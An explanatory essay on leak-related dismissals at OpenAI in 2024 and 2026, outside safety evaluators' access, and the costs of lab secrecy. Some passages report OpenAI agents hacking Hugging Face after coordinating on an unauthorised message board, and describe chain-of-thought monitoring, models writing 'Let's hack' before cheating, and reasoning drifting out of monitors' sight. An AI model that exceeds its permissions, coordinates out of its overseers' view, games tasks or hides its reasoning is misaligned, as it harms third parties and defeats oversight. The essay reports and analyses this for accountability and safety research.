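OpenAI's prediction-market case involved a different kind of misuse. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". On these markets, which include Polymarket, people bet on events such as whether a company will release a product by a certain date. OpenAI confirmed that its policies forbid using confidential information for personal gain, but it didn't name the employee or describe the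 bets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of Wired's report on the case.

A bet can leak information even if the bettor tells nobody. If the price of a contract on "released by Friday" jumps from 20 cents to 60, everyone watching the market learns that somebody is confident. Polymarket's transactions are public, but the names behind them are not. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that had bet on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. One person might own all 13 accounts, or each might have a different owner, and the owners might be employees, friends of employees or people at a supplier.

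Kalshi, a competing market, identified a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast who had bet about $4,000 on MrBeast's videos with near-perfect success. According to the Associated Press (2026), Kalshi fined the editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer fired him. Both the market and the company can therefore penalize an insider who bets.

### Aschenbrenner's security memo

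On April 11, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Its source was one person with knowledge of the situation. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to questions from The Logic, a Canadian news site (Hemmadi, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*).

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Aschenbrenner's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had joined OpenAI's superalignment team, created in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

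Aschenbrenner told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he described as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

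Within days, Aschenbrenner learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy, apparently because the board had pressured them over security. Human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said an HR employee told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He conceded that he might not have been at his most diplomatic.

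Sending a memo to directors isn't a leak in the usual sense, because directors are part of the company and are supposed to oversee its managers. Aschenbrenner himself distinguished the two when Patel seemed to conflate them. OpenAI might have objected to an employee bypassing his managers, but without the text of the warning, nobody outside the company can tell what rule it cited.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and Altman return. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who refused, despite what he described as pressure to sign. He thought by then that the board should probably go, but he objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board to replace it. OpenAI promoted him a few months before it dismissed him, and he recalled that Sutskever had warmly supported the promotion.

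### The document and the interview with a lawyer

In the spring of 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner in a conversation that, he said, quickly became adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on how much security AGI would need and on whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman, and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. Investigators spoke to some of his colleagues and went through all the digital records of his time at OpenAI. They found a document he had shared with outsiders, and OpenAI dismissed him.

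Aschenbrenner had written the document in a day, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team. It contained ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He sent it to three outside researchers for comments, using Google Docs and his work account. He said he had first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still had a link to internal slides, which the outsiders couldn't open. He maintained that OpenAI's staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time.

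When Aschenbrenner asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 to 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the dates were not secret, because the superalignment team had publicly set itself a four-year timeline. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* made the same point.

This is a good but incomplete defence of the dates. Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, so a reader could guess that OpenAI expected very capable AI at about that time. But the company had announced a deadline for solving a research problem, which isn't quite the same as a date when it expected to have AGI. The rest of the line may matter more if it revealed that OpenAI was planning for AGI without setting timelines for its own preparations, which was unflattering and not in the announcement. Aschenbrenner's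 summary is too brief to show what the line meant.

OpenAI also said he had been unforthcoming during the investigation, because he remembered discussing the ideas with outside researchers but not which of them had received the document, which was by then more than six months old. People are bad at remembering whom they have told things, as the experiment with famous faces showed. The sharing record for a Google Doc would have given investigators the names. The company also objected to how he had engaged on policy, citing a private message he had sent a colleague several months earlier and his comment to a couple of outside researchers, including one at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

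OpenAI dismissed him just before his first equity would have vested. He said OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, but he refused to sign the exit agreement that came with it.

Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports a separate allegation about Aschenbrenner. Several researchers said he told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (AI chips) OpenAI had, in front of other people at a holiday party. Two of them said they had overheard it. Spokespeople for both men denied the exchange took place, and Aschenbrenner's called the account "entirely false". OpenAI did not give the alleged remark as its reason for dismissing him.

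### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's questions about the interview. More than a week later, the blogger thezvi noted that nobody at OpenAI appeared to have denied Aschenbrenner's account. The blogger thought the account, if true and complete, would make the leak allegation "at best a pretext".

OpenAI responded in July, when the New York Times reported on a hack at the company. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation" (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024, reprinted in The Star). She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. OpenAI did not publish the document or explain why the line was confidential.

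The New York Times article also confused the order of events. Early in 2023 a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. Executives told staff that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer information had been stolen. The reporters wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach. In a part of the statement quoted by CryptoSlate, OpenAI answered that it had dealt with the breach and told its board about it before he joined.

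OpenAI's dates fit the rest of the record, since the superalignment team didn't exist until July. But Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already an employee. The Dwarkesh Podcast later clarified in a transcript footnote that an item it had linked was not the incident he meant. He probably meant a second incident that has never become public. In that case, OpenAI's point about the hack is correct but doesn't contradict his story.

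### Pavel Izmailov

Far less is public about Izmailov. The Information reported that he worked on reasoning and had previously spent time on the safety team. He and Aschenbrenner helped write the superalignment team's first major paper, published in December 2023, which tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one.

OpenAI has never said publicly what it believed Izmailov had leaked, who received it or how it found out. It also hasn't said whether one investigation covered both men or whether Izmailov had received a warning. He doesn't appear to have given his own account publicly. He later worked at Anthropic and became a professor at New York University.

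Reasoning was one of OpenAI's most closely guarded projects at the time, and the company released o1 five months later. There is no public evidence that the alleged leak concerned that work. He might equally have shared a draft with an academic, as Aschenbrenner says he himself did.

### How researchers became journalists

Some later articles state that the two men leaked to journalists. Gizmodo wrote this about both, citing The Information for the claim about Aschenbrenner. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) also cites The Information for the allegation that Aschenbrenner leaked to journalists.

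There is no public evidence that either of the two men OpenAI dismissed gave confidential information to a journalist. The Information's reporters wrote in their first report that it was "not clear what information the two fired staffers leaked". Silicon UK repeated that uncertainty in its summary of the report and mentioned that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. In the only detailed account of the case, Aschenbrenner's document went to three researchers, and he said OpenAI gave the same explanation when he and others pressed the company.

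The mistake probably came from the word "leak", which many people associate with the press. It makes the allegation sound more serious, because an employee who gives a document to a reporter normally expects it to become public, while a researcher who asks three colleagues in the field for comments normally expects them to keep the draft private. Both actions can break a confidentiality agreement, but most managers would punish them very differently.

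### A breach of the rules or a pretext

Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent an internal document to people outside the company. If he needed permission and didn't have it, he broke the rules, however harmless the contents were. He removed the reference to the cluster, which suggests he was careful but also means he decided for himself what was confidential. A company can reasonably object to that, since an employee may not know which details a competitor would find useful. In June 2024, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI described confidentiality as the one red line for staff who otherwise discussed AI risk freely.

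Izmailov's dismissal also somewhat supports the idea that OpenAI was enforcing a rule. Nobody has claimed that he wrote a security memo or annoyed the board's critics, so a grudge against Aschenbrenner wouldn't explain why both men lost their jobs. But this is weak evidence, because nobody outside the company knows what Izmailov did, and he had also worked with the superalignment team, whose loyalty the lawyer was asking about.

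The main evidence of a pretext is the order of events. Aschenbrenner says the investigators questioned him about his opinions and loyalty, and found the document when they searched his files. If so, the document can't have prompted the investigation. OpenAI may have been looking for the source of some other leak, which would explain a search but not questions about whether the government should be involved in AGI. However, these are only the questions Aschenbrenner chose to mention, and the lawyer may also have asked about documents and contacts.

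A search of everything a person has written at work will often find something to object to. As an invented example, if a safety researcher has a 5% chance each month of sending outsiders a passage that a strict reviewer would call confidential, the chance of at least one such passage over nine months, roughly the time Aschenbrenner spent at OpenAI, is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. If the monthly chance is 10%, it rises to 61%. If sharing drafts was as common as Aschenbrenner said, many of his colleagues could have failed the same search. thezvi argued that if this was the worst OpenAI could find, Aschenbrenner had been more careful than a typical lab employee.

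His most damaging claim is that OpenAI told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo, or more exactly because of the warning he had already received for it. Bourgeois denied that his concerns led to his departure. The two statements conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could say that it dismissed him for sharing the document, and that the earlier warning counted against him because he had bypassed his managers, whatever the memo was about. An employee would find that distinction hard to accept, because alerting the board required bypassing managers.

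OpenAI also had little need to invent an offence. Aschenbrenner worked at will, and he said it would have been reasonable for the company to let him go because they disagreed about its direction. However, firing someone for leaking is much easier to explain to colleagues than firing him for telling the board that the company's security was bad. Some colleagues found him difficult in any case, and one OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to anger his superiors to an alarming degree.

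Aschenbrenner probably did something that OpenAI could call a breach, and the company probably punished it more harshly because he had already angered its leaders. This conclusion depends heavily on his own account, which OpenAI has disputed only in general terms. In California whistleblower cases, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI would struggle to prove that if it really told Aschenbrenner that the memo had made the difference. But the memo might not have counted as a protected report, because the law covers reports of suspected legal violations, and weak security isn't necessarily illegal.

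The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated others who did the same thing. If safety researchers regularly sent drafts to outsiders in 2023 and none of them received more than a reminder, sharing the document can't on its own explain his dismissal. If OpenAI had dismissed others for it, his claim that such sharing was normal would look much weaker. OpenAI has these records but has not released them, and no court has examined the case.

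## The OpenAI dismissals of 2026 and contact with outside evaluators

In 2026 OpenAI and its safety staff again disagreed about what employees may share with outside researchers. The public learned on October 1 that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator the company had invited in, so his job included giving outsiders information that wasn't public.

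### Why safety staff share non-public information

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company lets outsiders assess its models because they can check its safety claims, notice what its own staff have missed and make the risks more visible to the public. They can't do much of this with published information alone. An evaluator investigating an incident may need training records, the model's unpublished reasoning and someone who can explain a strange log entry.

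OpenAI provided access of this kind after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt. They worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to METR's text reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. A month later METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident.

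A company can remove a sentence from an evaluator's report before publication, but it has to rely on the evaluator's own precautions to protect what its engineers say in meetings. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model may know which company built it, and even they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

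Sharing information with outside evaluators still means it can be stolen from them too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### What a clear permission contains

Suppose an evaluator asks a lab researcher, "Did anything in the training change before the agents started using the message board?" A useful answer might reveal an unpublished training method. The researcher could answer with some confidence if the lab had settled five things beforehand:

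| Part of the permission | What it might specify in this case |
|---|---|
| Named contact | Which researcher answers, and which three people at the evaluator may hear the answer |
| Scope | Training changes to the models involved in the incident, but nothing about later models |
| Redaction | Leave out chip counts and architecture, and have a colleague check written answers |
| Record | Put documents in one shared folder and note the topics of each conversation |
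| Approver | A named manager who decides doubtful cases the same day, with a deputy |

Quick access to an approver matters most when time is short. If METR's team had waited two days for an approved answer, it would have lost a third of its six days on site. A researcher who can't reach an approver must either hold up the investigation or guess what the company would allow.

With the record, the company can see what it has shared and the researcher can show that somebody approved. Leopold Aschenbrenner had no such record in 2024, when OpenAI faulted him for not remembering which outside researchers had received his document.

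Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests of whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous uses, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI set a narrow scope for the review, and a confidentiality agreement required METR to submit its public summary for review and approval. An agreement like this restricts what METR may repeat, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI employees may tell METR.

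### Three dismissals, three accounts

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said the same day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", violating its policies and breaking the trust its work required (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

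Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an October 8 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X.

Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to study monitorability, or how well people can detect a model's bad behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. He helped look for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. He wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job.

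According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak "made every effort" to follow them as they then stood. That is a more cautious claim than saying he followed them. Even someone whose job is to talk to METR can tell METR too much. But if the rules were changing from week to week, it matters a great deal whether he knew about the one he allegedly broke.

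Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, and had also taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Some new designs could move a model's reasoning into strings of numbers that nobody can read. He wanted a joint commitment because a lab that gives up such a design alone may fall behind its competitors.

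According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. His position was probably the most delicate of the three. Companies can't easily agree to limit a kind of architecture unless someone describes what the limit would rule out, and the people who most need that description presumably include researchers at rival labs.

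**Wang**, whom Forlini describes as a program manager, had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. The company told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it, but IT never did. Messages from her account and the executive's arrived in one inbox with nothing to distinguish them. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

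As she tells it, her case has nothing to do with outside evaluators. It should also be the easiest to check, since OpenAI's records would show when she asked IT for help, which messages she opened and when she reported it. If the records support her account, dismissing her for that alone would be very harsh.

### OpenAI's answer and the missing evidence

OpenAI replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had written on X that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term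 corporate interests.

OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not connect this to METR or the Hugging Face incident. If Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, the company gave him a more specific reason in private than it gave the public.

These statements do not give outsiders enough information to judge the case. OpenAI did not quote the policies, name the recipients of any information or say what each of the three people did. Its published Raising Concerns Policy refers staff to handbooks and other company policies for the rules on conduct. The phrase "pattern of misconduct" is especially hard to assess because it could mean that each person broke several rules or that three people each broke one.

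The researchers didn't prove their case either. Their letter contains no messages to METR, no documents that Balesni shared and no approvals from his managers. It doesn't name the senior people who supported his work. It also doesn't mention the disappearing Signal messages that, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI discovered before dismissing the researchers. They may have had an innocent reason for using disappearing messages.

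METR could clarify part of this, since it knows what Korbak told it. No title in its list of updates for October and early November is about the dismissals. It may have commented elsewhere, and its confidentiality duties to OpenAI could limit what it can say.

### The letter of October 8

The researchers addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which advise on or oversee safety at the company. They didn't ask for their jobs back or threaten to sue.

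They denied being the source for The Information's September 1 article about a technique that made the Astra models harder to monitor. They said they didn't know who the source was, and that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. This gives them a plausible motive for not leaking the information. But OpenAI's public statements never accused them of that leak, so their denial responds to a rumour and doesn't address the official allegation.

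They also mentioned a rumour among staff about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had no chance to correct what they believed was a mistaken assumption. If the memo did influence the decision, the failure to ask them about it would be a serious flaw in the investigation, because even an honest investigator can misread a document that nobody has explained. If the rumour was only gossip, it shows how quickly colleagues guess at reasons a company doesn't give.

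The letter made three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to give METR or others less access. As long as it relies on monitoring for safety, it should stop pursuing developments that make models harder to monitor. It should also reaffirm that researchers may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

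### The chilling effect

The letter mainly argues that the dismissals will frighten the remaining staff. If OpenAI can suddenly dismiss people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier, the letter argues, everyone else has to guess what is allowed. On X, Wang warned colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that they could be dismissed next.

The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to outside evaluators even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three people. If colleagues knew, for example, that Korbak had sent METR a file after his manager told him not to, they would learn to obey their managers. But if they know only that he "mishandled sensitive information" while working with METR, they may learn to avoid METR. Suppose an employee thinks each doubtful answer carries a 1% risk of dismissal. Over 30 answers, the risk comes to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or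 26%. Since the employee gains little personally by helping an evaluator, the sensible response to that risk is to send every question to a lawyer.

Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in the Fortune article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. The White House had agreed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies on September 29. Self-policing depends on staff noticing problems and being willing to describe them. Whistleblower laws give them only partial protection, because the laws mainly cover reports to authorities, and a technical conversation with METR is not such a report.

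Nobody has measured the effect on OpenAI's staff. A survey would be hard to trust, because the most frightened employees would be the least likely to answer honestly. There is weak evidence that OpenAI does not punish dissent as such. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition that took up Wang's term "pacing", and most of them presumably still had their jobs. But OpenAI itself supported the petition, so signing it may not have counted as dissent.

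### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI kept working with METR. On October 22 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for their staff to work inside the company.

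OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and discussions with employees. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they cover most of what a clear permission needs:

- **Scope.** For six weeks from early December, its staff may use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and see selected safety tests and records. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
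- **Contact and approver.** Disagreements go to a named point of contact, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. The committee receives the complete version.
- **Record.** Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

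Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desks.

Apollo's agreement deals more directly with what staff say. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public. But Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

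Under this rule, an employee's careless or mistaken remark won't appear in a report as if it were OpenAI's official position, and the employee has less reason to fear that colleagues will recognise their words. But the rule also lets the company delay or block a finding that rests on what a single engineer saw. It governs only what Apollo publishes, so a researcher in Korbak's position would also need a rule for staff that sets out what they may tell Apollo and who decides when they aren't sure.

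The agreements give independent evaluators less than Sam Altman promised on September 12, when he committed OpenAI to giving them ongoing access like that of an employee. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed and praised the choice of evaluators, but considered it a retreat from Altman's promise.

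The three researchers had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify narrower access. Access did turn out narrower than promised, but the dismissals may not have been the cause. OpenAI was setting conditions before the news broke. On September 22 it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Lawyers and security staff would probably have objected to employee-like access for outsiders anyway.

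### How 2026 compares with 2024

Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all maintained that what they did was normal at OpenAI.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, 2026 | Balesni, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contact | Three researchers he had asked for comments | METR, which OpenAI had invited in | People involved in talks between companies about monitorability |
| Why he thought it was allowed | Colleagues shared safety ideas all the time | It was his job | Senior people supported it and his managers knew |
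| Care he says he took | Removed a reference to a computing cluster | Tried to follow policies as they then stood | Removed sensitive details |

OpenAI had also objected to Aschenbrenner's comments to outsiders on AI policy. According to thezvi, several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were within the company's norms. Their accounts are better evidence than one man's alone, although people who have left a company may remember its rules as looser than they were.

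The resemblance between the two years is only weak evidence that the rules were unclear, because dismissed employees have a reason to call their behaviour normal whether or not it was. Suppose they would call it normal 90% of the time if the rules were unclear, and 60% of the time if they had knowingly broken a clear rule. Someone starting at 50% should then move to 60% after hearing one such claim, and to 69% after a second, independent one. Korbak and Balesni wrote their letter together, so their claims count as roughly one.

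A common practice can also break a clear rule. If OpenAI's policy required written approval for every document that left the company and half the safety team ignored it, the three could be right that what they did was normal, and the company could still be right that it broke the policy. The unfairness would then lie in enforcing the rule against a few people without warning, which is a different complaint from saying that nobody knew what the rule was.

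Korbak has the best argument that the rule was unclear. He was dealing with an unprecedented incident and an invited evaluator, under policies that he says OpenAI was still writing. Aschenbrenner chose his own readers, and nobody had assigned him to send them anything. Wang says in her defence that she opened an email by accident, so her case provides no evidence about the norms for talking to outsiders.

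The earlier dismissal also affects how much blame each side deserves for the 2026 dismissals. After 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had reason to know that they could be fired for sharing an internal document, even if they had removed the parts they thought sensitive. The company had just as much reason to know that its staff and managers had different ideas of what could be shared. A company can fix that with a page of written instructions, which an individual researcher has no power to issue.

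### The company's best reply

OpenAI could reply that a good purpose doesn't make a secret less valuable. RAND's study of algorithmic insights treats protecting them as a matter of national security as well as commerce. Safety researchers need to know how the newest models reason and how the company trained them, which is also what a competitor would most like to learn. When METR visited its office under agreed terms, OpenAI could share information and still control it. If an employee then continued the conversation elsewhere, the company lost that control, however much it trusted METR.

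It could add that Balesni's removal of sensitive details, like Aschenbrenner's, doesn't settle the matter, because an engineer on another team might see that a harmless-looking sentence reveals the design of the next model.

OpenAI also has the usual reasons to say little publicly about such a dismissal, so its silence about the details is weak evidence that it had no grounds for it.

These are good reasons to have strict rules and keep the shared material private, but much weaker reasons to keep the rules themselves private. OpenAI could publish its policy on working with evaluators without revealing anything about its models, as METR did with parts of its own. It could also say what kind of violation it found, such as sending an unreviewed document to someone outside an approved project. If its policies were as clear as it says, publishing them would support its case and let the remaining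 staff know what they may still say to METR.

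## What secrecy costs in open science and hiring

Restricting what researchers say and publish helps a lab keep more of its lead over competitors, but even clear restrictions have drawbacks. The lab gets fewer corrections and ideas from outsiders, and some of the people it wants to hire may prefer an employer that lets them take public credit for their work.

### Why a lab might want tight rules

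Listening costs a competitor or a foreign intelligence service much less than doing the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner and RAND's researchers make this argument, and they worry about both groups.

Buck doubts that the labs have many valuable secrets, and Sebastian Raschka expects job changes to spread whatever one company discovers. But keeping a secret can be worthwhile even if it eventually gets out. If an insight would reach competitors within a year anyway, a rule that stops someone from giving it away in the second month still protects it for up to ten more months.

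A lead might also give a lab time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead could be decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If developers share their code and science, they will tend to reach advanced AI at about the same time, and any lab that pauses to make its system safer risks losing the race. A lab a year ahead could spend six months on safety and still finish first.

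This argument depends on what the leading lab does with its lead. It might release stronger models sooner, and the secrecy that protected its lead would make this harder for outsiders to check. A rule that keeps Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, or the reverse, also does little for safety if both would take similar precautions. The argument is stronger for a lab that has publicly promised to slow down under stated conditions.

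Anthropic withholds most of its research on capabilities because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report (许, 2026), reports that Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks secret research, like published research, can speed up the development of harmful models. A company still uses the insights it keeps to itself, so secrecy slows progress only outside the company.

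### Why a lab might want looser rules

Outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss or prefer not to mention. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, asks how anyone can tell whether AI companies' claims are true and reproducible if the companies don't publish. In 2015 he pointed out the lack of peer-reviewed research from the blood-testing startup Theranos, which turned out to be a fraud.

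Publication also helps to correct honest mistakes. OpenAI's researchers published their advice to favour bigger models in January 2020, so researchers at DeepMind could test it and correct it with the Chinchilla result in March 2022. But publication had also spread the mistake, and in the meantime several labs, including DeepMind with Gopher, built models that were too big.

A defender of secrecy can fairly argue that labs have their own reasons to find such errors when they make a model worse, since a bad training recipe wastes money and lets competitors catch up. The argument is weaker for an overconfident safety claim, which may not hurt the company until something goes wrong.

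A paper doesn't necessarily let anyone check the result. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, cares whether companies release enough code, data or weights for others to verify their work and build on it. Ghosh told the same Chinese outlet's source that it matters little whether a company publishes in a journal or on a blog.

Academics also need this access for their own research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to the 2026 AI Index from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. University researchers can study open-weight models instead, but they can't use them to check a company's claims about its own systems.

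Companies also publish to improve their reputation, but even a famous paper can earn them little money. Google published the transformer in 2017 and patented parts of the technology, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, observes that nobody pays Google for it. 许 reports that Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, contrasts this with the drug industry, where patents can protect published discoveries. A drug company can test whether a competitor's pill contains its molecule, but an AI lab usually can't see how a competitor trained a model.

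Safety findings may deserve different treatment. Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was probably good even if sharing other science was risky. But safety findings can reveal training methods. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

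### A safety paper by researchers at rival labs

Competitors can still work together on safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) asked AI developers to preserve people's ability to read how models reason. Its 41 authors included 11 people from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Meta. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, worked elsewhere at the time.

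A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. While a transformer produces a token, information passes from its earlier layers to its later ones, and it can return to the earlier layers only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the text, where a person or another model can look for signs of trouble. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. But they don't need to write anything down on easier tasks, so a harmless-looking chain of thought doesn't prove that a model is safe.

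Korbak and colleagues warned that labs could accidentally lose the ability to monitor their models' reasoning. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If it also rewards reasoning that looks good, the text may stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. New designs might let models reason without words. The researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

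Researchers soon responded to the request for measurements. By October, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered a prompt that lets a capable language model score whether a chain of thought is legible and whether it covers the reasoning a reader would need. Because the prompt is public, competitors and students can use it as easily as the lab that trained the model.

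The July paper did not bind any company, because its authors wrote as individuals. Balesni was still seeking a joint commitment a year later. The labs might also have reached the same conclusions separately, since OpenAI's researchers had already published on the subject.

The paper relies mostly on published studies, so writing it probably didn't require disclosing any secrets. It is good evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety under existing confidentiality rules, but weaker evidence that they need to relax those rules. Following its advice could be harder, because a lab that publicly explained why a new model's reasoning had become less readable might reveal how it had trained the model.

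### What scientists will give up in order to publish

Economists have used job offers to estimate how much researchers value the freedom to publish. Comparing salaries alone is misleading, because the best scientists often get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose employers would pay a brilliant biologist $150,000 in a secret job or $120,000 in an open one, and an average biologist $100,000 or $80,000. If the brilliant biologist takes the open job and the average one takes the secret job, open jobs seem to pay $20,000 more, even though each biologist would earn 20% less in an open job than in a secret one.

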